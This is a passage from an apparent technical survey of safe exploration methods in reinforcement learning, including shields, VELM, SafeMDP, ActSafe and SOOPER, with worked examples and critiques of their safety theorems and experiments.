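In a comparison version, the agent picks its random moves only from the allowed actions. This restricted agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found at least one acceptable route. In some environments this made no significant difference to the reward, because the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity it prevented the agent from finding more promising routes. Maps of the states visited in antlion show the same effect. Even with random moves outside the shield, agents with robust intervals kept to a few narrow paths, while the agent with the oracle shield explored more freely around its route.

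In every 100 steps, the agent makes an average of five choices outside the shield, which doesn't check them. Any guarantee the intervals give about allowed actions doesn't cover these choices. Brorholt and colleagues accept this, saying that violations may be unavoidable when nobody knows the probabilities beforehand.

The agent in these experiments explores at random, without a novelty reward. The paper suggests replacing the random moves with a preference for states and actions that the agent has seldom tried, but leaves this to future work. Such an agent would collect useful data faster. It would also choose blocked actions more often if the preference applied on every step, so the designer would need a separate limit on how often it may leave the shield. An action whose whole interval lies above the allowed risk has already proved too risky, so the designer could give it no novelty bonus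 and let the agent spend its unshielded moves on the undecided actions.

### Learning a formula for the environment

Counting outcomes works for a few thousand states, but a robot with continuous positions and speeds never visits exactly the same state twice. Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* addresses this with VELM, a system that learns a formula for predicting the next state from the current state and action. VELM then computes which states are safe according to that formula.

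The first policy explores without any protection, because VELM has no model yet. VELM then uses *symbolic regression*, a search through possible mathematical expressions, to look for a formula f that fits the data. The formula may contain constants, variables, the four arithmetic operations, sines and cosines. For CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, VELM learned that the cart's next position is its current position plus 0.02 times its speed, and it found longer expressions for the other variables.

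No formula fits noisy data exactly, so VELM adds a margin of error. It takes the largest prediction error ε in the data and predicts a range,

F(s, a) = f(s, a) ± ε

instead of a single next state. A simple formula suits reachability analysis. Neural network models would be harder to use, because the analysis has to round each predicted set of states outwards, and the excess builds up over many steps.

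VELM trains a neural policy in the learned model, but verifying that policy would be too difficult, so it also trains a simpler controller to imitate the network, with a separate linear rule for each time step. During this training, the analysis measures how far the controller's reachable states extend into the unsafe region. VELM penalizes this distance increasingly heavily, adjusting the controller until the analysis finds no unsafe states.

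The sets of states that this linear controller can reach become the shield. At each step, VELM checks whether every state in the predicted range for the network's action lies inside one of the verified sets up to that point. If so, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the linear controller takes over. The robot then adds the new data to its record. If an observation falls outside the predicted range, VELM learns a new formula.

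Its proof is relative to the learned formula and margin. If δ_M bounds the probability that a next state falls outside the predicted range, the robot is safe at step t with a probability of at least

(1 − δ_M)^t

With δ_M = 0.001, this comes to 82 per cent after 200 steps. To reach 99 per cent, δ_M has to be about 0.00005.

The proof also requires δ_M to hold for every state and action, but VELM estimates the margin only from transitions it has seen. Suppose it has recorded 20,000 transitions and the next one comes from the same conditions. The chance that the new transition has the largest error so far would be about 0.00005, which is just low enough. The real chance is slightly higher because VELM fitted the formula to the same data. But a curious agent changes its behaviour to reach different conditions, where errors larger than any on record could be common. The shield keeps the agent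 inside the verified sets, but those sets depend partly on the formula and may include states the robot has never visited. The list of permitted operations also has no "if", so a formula that describes driving across a roof well may not predict what happens beyond the edge.

### How well the learned formulas worked

Wang and Zhu ran VELM on ten simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. It used SAC, a standard algorithm that explores through randomness in its policy, without a novelty reward. Violations were close to zero after the first policy, which ran without a shield. VELM had 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method that learns a neural network model and shields only a few steps ahead. It also intervened less often in most tasks. In CartPole, VELM's shield replaced 12 per cent of the actions, compared with 81 per cent for SPICE's.

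In CartPoleMove, the reward is the square of the cart's distance from the centre, so the best policy moves the cart and pole close to the unsafe region without entering it. VELM had nearly no violations on this task, which suggests that a good formula can handle an agent that a reward draws to the edge of the safe region. A novelty bonus can draw the agent there too, but it is harder to handle because it may also draw the agent to places where the formula is wrong.

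VELM earned about as much reward as an agent without safety restrictions in nine of the ten tasks. The exception was a model of a molecular network with seven variables, where the agent starts near the unsafe region and the shield replaced 49 per cent of its actions. On average, VELM spent 9 per cent of its running time learning the formula and 28 per cent building the shield, which took between 11 seconds and 13 minutes per task.

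### Testing actions in a learned simulation

A short formula can't describe a video game screen, so *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a neural network model and replaces reachability analysis with sampling. Its agent is based on DreamerV2, which learns to compress screen images into a *latent state*, a compact internal description, and to predict how that state will change.

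Before each move, the agent simulates 512 possible futures in the learned model, each up to 15 steps long. Other networks estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step, which extends the lookahead to 30 steps, or two seconds of play. Goodall and Belardinelli accept a 10 per cent risk of a violation within that time but subtract 9 percentage points to allow for sampling error. The shield lets the agent act only if at most five of the 512 simulations (1 per cent) predict a violation. Otherwise, a second policy takes over, trained to minimize predicted violations regardless of the score.

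An agent can estimate risk from simulated crashes, which do no harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an estimate from 512 simulations is off by more than 9 percentage points is at most about 1 in 2,000. But this bound covers only the risk in the agent's own model, which may differ from the real risk. Goodall and Belardinelli prove their bounds for simulations that follow the game's true dynamics, and leave the error of the learned model to future work. The model also has to learn what a violation is from labelled examples in the agent's experience, so simulation doesn't remove the need for real violations.

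They tested the method on two games, with one random seed each and 40 million frames of training.

| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Best score without shield | Best score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27 per cent in Assault, where the agent must avoid lasers and keep its weapon from overheating. In Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine with limited oxygen, violations fell by 69 per cent, but thousands remained. Goodall and Belardinelli call the results preliminary, and with only one run per game, it is unclear how much of the difference is luck. The agents explored through randomness in their policies, without a novelty reward.

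Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, use a classifier made of many decision trees as the shield, rather than predicting future states. The classifier learns from the agent's failures which actions are unsafe in which states. If the classifier keeps rejecting the agent's proposed actions, the agent carries out its first choice anyway. The method aims to prevent repeated mistakes, so it doesn't protect against the first mistake of each kind, and it has no proof of safety.

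### When observations contradict the verified model

All these methods build a safety model from data. An engineer can instead start with an already verified model and watch for signs that it is wrong. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer base *justified speculative control* on this idea and apply it to a car that follows another car.

The designer describes the car's motion with equations and writes a controller that permits several actions in each situation. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks that none of the permitted actions can lead to a collision if the equations are right. The software uses this proof to derive two tests that run while the car drives. The *controller monitor* checks whether the verified controller permits a proposed action. The *model monitor* checks whether the last observed movement agrees with the equations.

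Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 50 metres and is closing at 2 metres per second. The follower brakes so that the closing speed falls by 1 metre per second each second. The equations predict a gap of 50 − 2 + 0.5 = 48.5 metres after one second. If the sensors measure 48.5, the agent chooses its next action from the verified ones. If they measure 46.5, the model monitor's check fails and the agent may choose any action. The monitor repeats the check after every step, so the restrictions return as soon as the car's movement matches the equations again.

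Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe throughout learning if the model's equations are accurate. The monitor detects an error in them only after it has affected the car, so it cannot prevent a collision if that is the first unexpected movement.

They lift the restrictions because the proof no longer applies. On ice, the action that was proved safe might be the wrong one, and an agent confined to it could never discover a better response. But a wrong model can still contain useful information. If the gap to the car ahead unexpectedly changes by two metres, the agent still has reason to prefer braking to accelerating.

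In their first experiment, they used accurate equations and trained agents by Q-learning, without a novelty reward. They tested each final policy from 12,848 starting positions. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary agent crashed from 82 per cent of these positions, while the agent with the monitors never crashed. But neither agent had learned the task well. The agent with the monitors fell too far behind the other car from 96 per cent of the positions and followed it properly from only 4 per cent, and the ordinary agent followed it properly from fewer than 1 per cent.

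In a second experiment, they shortened the gap by two units at random on 5 per cent of steps, a disturbance the equations did not account for. The agent with the monitors then crashed from between 3 and 7 positions, depending on how long it had trained, compared with more than 10,500 for the ordinary agent. This may be partly because a brief disturbance lifts the restrictions for only one decision. The experiment doesn't test a model that stays wrong for a long time.

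A novelty reward could make such an agent more dangerous. A prediction-error bonus is large when an outcome contradicts what the agent has learned. If the verified model makes the same prediction as the agent, the outcome contradicts that model too, and the monitor lifts the restrictions at the same moment. The agent would then have an incentive to explore further and no restrictions on what it tries.

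Fulton and Platzer also tested a reward with the opposite effect. When the monitor fails, this version rewards the agent for getting closer to behaviour that the model can explain. It reduced the number of starting positions that led to a crash from 41 to 34 with disturbances on half of all steps, and from 3 to 2 with disturbances on 5 per cent. These gains are small, but they suggest that the agent should move back towards behaviour the model can explain after the monitor fails. Platzer's later talk, *Safe AI for CPS*, describes using several models to deal with uncertainty. If an observation ruled out one of them, the others could still restrict what the agent does next.

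## Using curiosity to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe

A robust shield that learns by counting outcomes can block an untried action forever, because only trying the action produces data about it. If similar situations have similar consequences, an agent can avoid this by measuring the danger in a place it knows to be safe and inferring something about the danger nearby. Several algorithms use this idea and restrict an agent's curiosity to its *safe set*, the states or policies that its current knowledge certifies as meeting the safety constraint. What the agent learns there may certify nearby states or policies too, which enlarges the set it can explore.

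### How one measurement certifies its surroundings

Imagine a robot on an uneven hillside. The cost of a position is the tilt of the ground as a fraction of the tilt at which the robot would slide, so the limit is 1. The designer knows that the cost changes by at most 0.2 per metre. The robot measures 0.4 where it stands, with an error of at most 0.1. The true cost there is at most 0.5, so it cannot exceed 1 anywhere within

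(1 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2.5 metres

of the robot. One measurement has certified all this ground, although the robot has not set foot on it. If the robot keeps measuring the same spot until the error is only 0.02, the worst case falls to 0.42 and the certified distance grows to 2.9 metres.

By the usual square-root rule, cutting the error to a fifth takes about 25 times as many measurements. Moving is often more efficient. If the robot drives 2 metres and measures 0.5 ± 0.1, it can certify another 2 metres from that single reading, up to 4 metres from the start. Precision matters more near the limit, where cutting the error on a reading of 0.85 from ± 0.1 to ± 0.02 increases the additional distance certified from 0.25 metres to 0.65.

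The robot uses curiosity to choose where to measure next. Among the certified positions from which the safe set could still grow, it picks the one with the widest error bar. Ground outside the set gets no bonus, however novel it is. If a band of steep ground surrounds a safe plateau, the robot will never certify the plateau, because the distance it can certify from a safe position cannot extend across ground that is too steep.

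### SafeOpt and SafeMDP

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the method as SafeOpt. One of their applications was choosing how to stimulate the spinal cords of injured patients, where some settings might cause pain. SafeOpt uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimated value and a standard deviation, which is small near settings already tried. Here a higher value is better and the value must stay above a threshold h. If l(x) is the lower end of the error bar for setting x, SafeOpt certifies every setting x′ for which

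l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the settings and L is the fastest rate at which the value can change. This is the hillside calculation with the sign reversed. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain setting among those that might enlarge the safe set and those that might be the best.

Unlike a patient, who can switch directly between any two settings, a robot has to travel between states. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore added two conditions in SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. The robot must be able to reach a new state from its current safe set and return through certified states. In SafeMDP, the result of every action is known and only the safety of states is uncertain, so the algorithm can check both conditions by searching a map.

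They tested it on a simulated rover in a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could not leave. Each version ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Exploration rule | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| SafeMDP without a preference for states that could enlarge the safe set | Safe, but explored only a small part |
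| No requirement to be able to return | Soon had no safe path to its next target |
| No safety requirement | Entered the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The agents in the first two rows are both curious and safe. The second agent measured wherever it was most uncertain, including places where a measurement could not certify anything new, so curiosity alone was not enough to expand the set of policies known to be safe efficiently.

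SafeMDP also has a theorem, under which every state the rover visits is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For this, the error bars have to extend √β standard deviations on either side of the estimate, with

β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

where B limits how rough the safety function can be, γ measures how much t measurements could reveal, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the error bars at the tenth measurement would extend more than 200 standard deviations each way. The rover used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. Its clean record is therefore experimental evidence, and the theorem does not cover it.

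Doubling the number of measurements also multiplies a Gaussian process's computing time by about eight. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of measurements taken within a radius λ. Each new measurement then takes the same time to process, however many came before. On grid worlds and Martian terrain, their algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process method, without violating a safety constraint. But its error bars never shrink below L · λ, because nearby measurements may differ from the value at the exact spot. On the hillside, reducing the error to 0.02 would require a radius below 0.1 metres, which leaves few measurements to average.

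Like SafeMDP, this algorithm assumes that each action has one known outcome. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe-set expansion to environments where actions have random outcomes. Its algorithm checks that the agent can reach new states and return from them despite the randomness.

### From safe places to safe policies

The options in SafeOpt can also be policies. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), each option is a setting of a drone's flight controller, and the safe set contains the settings that perform above a threshold. The designer supplies one safe setting to start from. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several constraints.

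This works for a controller with a few parameters. If each parameter has 100 possible values, three parameters give a million combinations, but ten give 10²⁰. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) trained neural policies with 750,000 parameters. Its algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of what actions do and uses that model to judge any policy it considers, instead of listing the policies.

ActSafe builds on OPAX, a curious agent without safety constraints that Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, designed to learn how a system behaves before it has any task. The OPAX model gives an estimate μ(s, a) of the next state and an error bar based on σ(s, a), which measures epistemic uncertainty. Sukhija and colleagues proved that the information an agent gains from an episode is at most

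½ · Σ log(1 + σ²(s, a) / σ_w²)

where σ_w is the standard deviation of the random noise and the sum runs over the steps of the episode and the components of the state. OPAX looks for the policy that makes this sum largest. Since it doesn't know exactly where a policy would lead, it assumes the most informative outcome that its error bars allow.

"Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems" proves that, for Gaussian-process models of sufficiently smooth systems, OPAX reduces the model's uncertainty to zero everywhere the agent can reach. In simulations, OPAX reduced uncertainty faster than random exploration, and its model was good enough for tasks the agent had not practised. But the states the agent can reach include unsafe ones.

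### How ActSafe decides which policies are safe

ActSafe works in episodes of T steps and updates its model after each one. The safety constraint requires J(π), the expected total cost of an episode under policy π, to stay within a budget d. The cost of each action in each state is given, but ActSafe has to learn which states the actions lead to.

ActSafe needs a *calibrated model*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state (before noise) lies within an error bound βσ of the model's estimate for every state and action, after every episode. The *plausible models* are the dynamics that fit within all the error bounds so far. ActSafe calculates a pessimistic cost P(π), the expected cost of policy π under the worst plausible model.

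The safe set begins with policies that the designer knows to be safe. After each episode, ActSafe adds any policy π that is close enough to a policy π′ already in the set:

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) corresponds to the worst-case cost of 0.5 on the hillside, and D(π, π′) corresponds to the cost that moving away could add. D is an upper bound on how much the cost of π could exceed the cost of π′, and it depends on how much the two policies' actions differ in the states that π′ visits.

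D grows quickly. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of up to 1 each, and the new policy's actions could shift each next state by a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation. One term in D multiplies this thousandth by the 100 steps and the maximum cost per step, which gives 0.1, then sums that over the 100 steps, so D is at least 10. With a budget of 25, ActSafe could add the new policy only if the old one had a pessimistic cost of 15 or less.

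Calculating D for every pair of policies is impractical, so the working version drops it and allows any policy whose own pessimistic cost is within the budget. Suppose the budget is 1. Under the plausible models, policy A has a cost between 0.2 and 0.6, and policy B, which passes through less familiar states, has a cost between 0.1 and 1.4. OPAX would choose B for its novelty. An agent that relied on the model's average prediction, say 0.75, would also allow B. ActSafe runs A first. If the data from A narrow B's range to between 0.4 and 0.9, ActSafe can run B in the next episode.

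As and colleagues describe this simpler safe set as a subset of the original one, but that does not follow from the definitions, because a policy could have a low pessimistic cost without being close to any policy in the original set. The safety argument holds without this claim, since the pessimistic cost accounts for the true dynamics whenever the model is calibrated. A more practical problem is that the designer's safe policies may fail the simpler test at first, when the error bars are still wide.

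ActSafe explores in two stages. In the first, it ignores the task and picks the allowed policy with the highest expected sum of σ over the episode. Like OPAX, it uses optimistic estimates of how much it will learn, but its estimates of cost are pessimistic. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the task reward and looks for the best policy among those it classifies as safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) criticises this order because the first stage explores policies unrelated to the task and allows arbitrarily poor performance.

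### What the theorem promises

As and colleagues prove their guarantee, Theorem 4.8, for the original version with D. It has four assumptions.

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Similar states and actions have similar costs and next states, with known limits on the rate of change, and every policy is continuous | Makes it possible to calculate D |
| The noise is Gaussian, independent at each step and equally strong everywhere | Lets the proof turn errors in the predicted state into errors in cost |
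| The designer supplies at least one safe policy | Gives the safe set a starting point |
| The dynamics belong to a family of functions defined by the Gaussian process, with a roughness of at most B | Makes the model calibrated |

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n.

The single δ covers the whole of training, however many episodes it takes.

The proof starts from the designer's safe policies. If the model is calibrated, the true dynamics are among the plausible models, so a policy's pessimistic cost P is never below its true cost. The true cost of a new policy π exceeds that of π′, a policy already in the safe set, by at most D, so it is at most P(π′) + D. ActSafe adds π only if that sum is within the budget. Each added policy is therefore safe if the earlier members were.

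The novelty reward plays no part in this argument. ActSafe could pick policies from the set by any rule and be equally safe. Curiosity matters for the second half of the theorem, which concerns how far the set grows. Consider all the policies that an agent could certify in H rounds of expansion if it knew every cost to within ε. After n* episodes, ActSafe can find a policy whose task reward is within ε of the best of these. The number n* is the smallest that satisfies

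n* / (γβ⁴) ≥ (H + 1) · T⁶ · K / ε²

where γ measures how much n* episodes could reveal, β scales the error bars, and K collects constants such as the noise level and the number of state variables. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64. With 100 steps, T⁶ alone is a trillion, so the formula shows that n* is finite but doesn't help a designer decide when to stop exploring.

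ActSafe aims to perform well only relative to the policies it can reach safely. It does not aim to be asymptotically optimal in every environment, so the theorem that such asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated does not apply to it.

### Results on a pendulum and a cart

As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian-process models. One task was to swing up a pendulum without ever exceeding a set speed (a violation budget of zero). The other was to swing up a pole on a cart, with a small budget for straying too far from the centre. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan the swing-up.

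ActSafe did not violate the safety constraints while exploring in either task. OPAX did, and so did a version of ActSafe that replaced the worst plausible model with the average prediction. That version was just as curious and had the same kind of model, so the difference came from ActSafe's pessimism. In the pendulum task, ActSafe and OPAX both covered the state space well, but only OPAX left the safe region. ActSafe earned a lower task reward than the other two methods.

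These programs only approximated the algorithm in the theorem. They estimated the pessimistic cost by simulating a number of trajectories and taking the worst, which can miss dangerous ones. The theorem also cannot cover a budget of exactly zero. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so every policy has at least a tiny chance of exceeding the speed limit. Its expected cost is therefore above zero, and the designer could not supply a safe policy.

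### Learning from camera images

As and colleagues also tested a version that learns from images in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without exceeding a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. This version measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement σ between several neural networks, which is also the intrinsic reward during the first stage. Disagreement makes the agent more cautious too, because ActSafe replaces the cost of each step with

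c(s, a) + λ · σ(s, a)

where λ sets the degree of pessimism. An unfamiliar action thus looks both more interesting and more expensive. A large enough λ would make the estimate truly pessimistic, but As and colleagues chose λ by experiment, so the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

Networks with random starting weights cannot predict which actions are safe. Every agent therefore had a warm-up of 200,000 steps (about 200 episodes, or 4 per cent of the training data) during which nothing enforced the safety constraint. As and colleagues compare the warm-up to collecting data in a controlled, supervised setting. A robot that could wreck itself in one fall would need that supervision, because ActSafe does not protect it during the warm-up.

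After the warm-up, ActSafe had significantly fewer safety violations than the three baseline algorithms. One baseline, LAMBDA, earned slightly more task reward but was much less safe. With a more complex robot, Doggo, the gap in reward was moderate. A separate test kept the warm-up but replaced ActSafe's optimizer with a more common one. ActSafe's optimizer penalizes policies more and more steeply as they approach the safety limit. With the replacement, the agent failed to stay within the limit, so the result depended on the optimizer as well as on pessimism and curiosity.

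Curiosity mattered most when the task reward was rare. In three such tasks, ActSafe broke the constraint once and did far better than an agent that pursued only the task reward. In a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, an agent that explored with random actions failed because the model it learned was too poor.

The safety constraint helped in that last task. ActSafe could solve it after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that OPAX was slower because it explored a much larger range of states, many of them unsafe and irrelevant to the task. A constraint can therefore speed up a curious agent when the rewards lie inside the safe region, though the pendulum result shows that it can also lower the final reward.

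A simulator can replace the warm-up. In another test, the agent explored a simulated environment for 300,000 steps and then moved to one with different motor strength or floor friction. Without both pessimism and the special optimizer, it sometimes exceeded the budget after the move.

### Where the prior knowledge comes from

Yarden As and colleagues suggest taking the first safe policies from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. A policy that is safe in a simulator may not be safe on the real robot, and the theorem cannot correct for unsafe starting policies. The starting set also limits how far the agent can explore. For example, a robot on a hillside cannot reach a plateau if a band too steep to cross safely lies in between.

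Errors about smoothness are harder to notice. Suppose the cost on the hillside can change by up to 0.5 per metre, but the designer believes the limit is 0.2. After its first reading of 0.4 ± 0.1, the robot still certifies 2.5 metres, but only the first metre is sure to be safe. At 2.5 metres, the cost could be as high as 1.75. No finite rate of change is correct at the edge of a roof, where the ground drops away.

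The roughness limit B in the theorems for SafeOpt, SafeMDP and ActSafe is even more abstract. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody knows how to derive such a limit from engineers' practical knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong limit led to significant safety violations in experiments, and concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on such a limit.

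The 2024 paper proposes an algorithm that needs only limits on the rate of change and the measurement noise. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that these limits are usually unknown too, and instead estimates the roughness from data, with a proof of safety. Any such estimate needs further assumptions, because gradual change in the measured region cannot rule out an abrupt change outside it.

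With neural networks, there is the added problem that their uncertainty estimates may be poorly calibrated. Where the networks are all confidently wrong, the agent gets almost no curiosity bonus for investigating, so it has little incentive to discover the error. Pessimism also adds almost no safety margin to the estimated cost, so it does little to limit the effects of the error.

Even when every assumption holds, ActSafe limits only the expected cost of an episode, so an individual episode can exceed the budget. SafeMDP's theorem is stricter because it covers every state the robot visits, but it requires a deterministic environment in which the robot knows where each action leads.

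### Why this differs from a machine-checked proof

Theorem 4.8 is about a learning procedure, whereas the proof that the theorem prover KeYmaera X produced for Fulton and Platzer's car is about one particular controller and has no failure probability.

ActSafe's guarantee has a failure probability, δ, because the agent builds its safe set from a random sample of data. Suppose 100 robots explore independently with δ = 0.05. The theorem allows an average of five of them to rely on error bars that are wrong somewhere. A wrong error bar may never lead to a violation, but nobody can tell which robots are affected until an observation contradicts it.

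The two kinds of proof also differ in how closely they match the software that runs. The theorem by As and colleagues applies to an algorithm that searches every policy and every plausible model exactly, but the programs they ran approximate both searches. Fulton and Platzer derived their monitors from the verified proof, so the monitors test the conditions that the proof requires.

Both proofs fail if their assumptions about the world are wrong, but some assumptions are easier to test than others. An equation predicts where the car will be in one second, so one surprising measurement can show that it is wrong. Measurements can also show that the roughness limit B is too low, but never that it is high enough.

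Designers can combine the two approaches, as Brorholt and colleagues do by using a model checker to compute the worst case over statistical PAC intervals. A verifier could do the same for ActSafe by checking a policy against every plausible model instead of a sample of simulated trajectories. The result would still depend on calibration and hold only with probability 1 − δ, but the verifier could no longer miss a dangerous trajectory that the models allow. The obstacle is computing time, because the verifier would have to analyse a new neural policy and a new set of models before every episode.

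## Exploring with a backup policy and a learned simulation

ActSafe must check whether a whole policy is safe before the agent runs it. An agent with a *backup policy*, a cautious policy that its designer believes is safe, can postpone this check. It starts an episode with an uncertified policy and switches to the backup while the backup can still keep it within its safety constraint. Mentee, the agent with a mentor, also gives up control, but it does so to explore, whereas this agent does the exploring itself.

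### Keeping enough of the budget for the rescue

Wendl, As and colleagues built SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, around this idea. Suppose the delivery drone has a budget of 10 steps per flight inside a no-fly zone. Under its backup policy, the drone flies slowly around the zone, or leaves if it is already inside.

Before each step, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the flight would cost if the drone took the proposed action and then followed the backup. SOOPER simulates the flight in its average model and, like the image-based version of ActSafe, adds a surcharge for epistemic uncertainty to the cost of each step:

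Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ · (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ · σ(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

Here c is the cost of a step and λ · σ is the penalty added to it. If the model is calibrated and λ is large enough, Q is never below the worst case over all plausible models.

SOOPER also keeps an account C of the discounted costs that the drone has already paid in this flight. At step t, the exploring policy keeps control if

C + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

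where d is the budget. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action.

Suppose there is no discounting and the drone has incurred a cost of 4 out of the 10 it is allowed. The proposed action leads through one more cell of the zone, at a cost of 1, and the backup would then need at most 4 to get out. Q is therefore 5 and the total is 9, so the drone takes the action, bringing its incurred cost to 5. The next proposed action leads deeper into the zone and has a Q of 6. The total would be 11, so the backup takes over. The previous check already included the cost of leaving from this cell, which is at most 4, so the flight ends with a total of at most 9.

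The account lets the drone enter places that the backup policy would avoid. For example, the drone can detour through the zone if it has used nothing from the account, but not if it has already used 8.

### Risks that leave no trace in the account

If the wind is random, the 4 in this example is an average, so a single flight can exceed the budget. An expected-cost budget allows this, but randomness also causes another problem for the rule.

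In the four-step task from the discussion of probabilistic shields, action B crashes with probability 0.1 and action A is harmless. Suppose a crash costs 1, the budget is 0.2, and the backup always chooses A. Until the agent crashes, its account is at 0 and another B has an expected cost of 0.1, so the rule allows B at all four steps, as the shield did. If the agent chooses B whenever allowed, the expected cost of the episode is 0.34, well over the budget. This happens because the account includes only the costs the agent has incurred, not the risks it took without crashing.

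Wendl and colleagues state a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The theorem's smoothness assumptions exclude the sudden jumps in the four-step task, but replacing them with a steep enough slope in the cost would give nearly the same figures. The rule as stated therefore doesn't seem sufficient for the theorem when outcomes are random, though each check does cover the backup's cost when outcomes are certain, as in the drone's flight.

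### A simulation that ends when the backup takes over

After each real episode, SOOPER updates its simulation model with the new data and trains the exploring policy on simulated flights, where entering the no-fly zone does no harm.

A simulated flight ends when the switching rule would call the backup. The policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of what the backup would earn from that point, in place of all later rewards. Suppose a shortcut through the zone would earn 8, but the simulated drone always triggers the backup halfway, and the backup's slow route earns 3. A route along the edge of the zone earns 6 without triggering the backup, so the policy learns to take that route. If real data later shrink the model's error bars, Q falls, and a simulated flight may complete the shortcut and earn the 8.

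This early ending teaches the agent to do without its backup. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early ending in two tasks, the agent continued to incur high costs, because its simulated experience contained no sign that the backup would intervene. With the early ending, the backup took over less and less often as training went on.

The policy also receives a bonus for uncertainty. It maximizes

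E[ Σ γᵗ · (r̃(sₜ, aₜ) + (λ₁ + λ₂) · σ(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

where r̃ is the task reward with the early ending. The weight λ₁ pays for exploring, which means looking for policies with a higher reward. The weight λ₂ pays for expanding, which means collecting data that lower Q and so let the agent go further before the backup takes over. An agent that looked only for reward might never collect the data that would open the shortcut, because those data may lie in places where it expects to earn little. Both weights multiply the same σ, so the program needs only one bonus. SOOPER therefore doesn't need ActSafe's separate first stage and pursues the task from the first episode.

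Wendl and colleagues varied the size of the bonus in a cart-and-pole task. With a small bonus, the agent explored too little to enlarge the safe region. It spent too many episodes exploring when the bonus was large, and earned less reward. The agent lost the least reward over all of training with an intermediate bonus.

### What SOOPER's theorems assume and promise

The safety theorem makes the same kinds of assumptions as ActSafe's about noise, smoothness and calibration, and it needs a backup that stays within the budget under every model plausible at the start. It also needs a large surcharge:

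λ = K · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ_w

where n is the number of state variables, β scales the error bars, σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise, and K is a constant at least as large as the highest cost per step. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2, σ_w = 0.1 and K = 1, λ is 5,940. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the cost of a single step, more than half the drone's budget. An agent with so large a surcharge would hardly leave its backup's side. In the experiments, λ was a setting to adjust, and in the cart-and-pole task higher values kept the agent within its budget more consistently at little cost in reward.

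A second theorem limits the *cumulative regret*, the total reward that the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. It grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the episodes could reveal about the environment. If Γ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would bring 10 times the regret, and the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. But Γ normally grows with N, and the bound guarantees a vanishing average loss only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is just 10 after ten million episodes. Unlike ActSafe's theorem, which covers only the final policy's reward, this one counts every episode, including those in which the backup took over.

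### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The working version of SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement as σ. Wendl and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks. They trained a cautious policy in an environment with altered dynamics, then used it both as the backup and as the starting point for learning in the true environment. The largest average cost recorded during training stayed within the limit in all five tasks. SOOPER also earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. The comparison included SAILR, an earlier method with a backup policy, and two standard algorithms for constrained problems.

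SOOPER also stayed within its limit when it learned from camera images and when its backup came from a fixed set of two million recorded transitions instead of a simulator. The theorem requires Gaussian noise that is simply added to the next state. Another test did not meet this requirement, because random disturbances of up to 0.25 affected actions that range from −1 to 1, but SOOPER remained safe and lost no performance.

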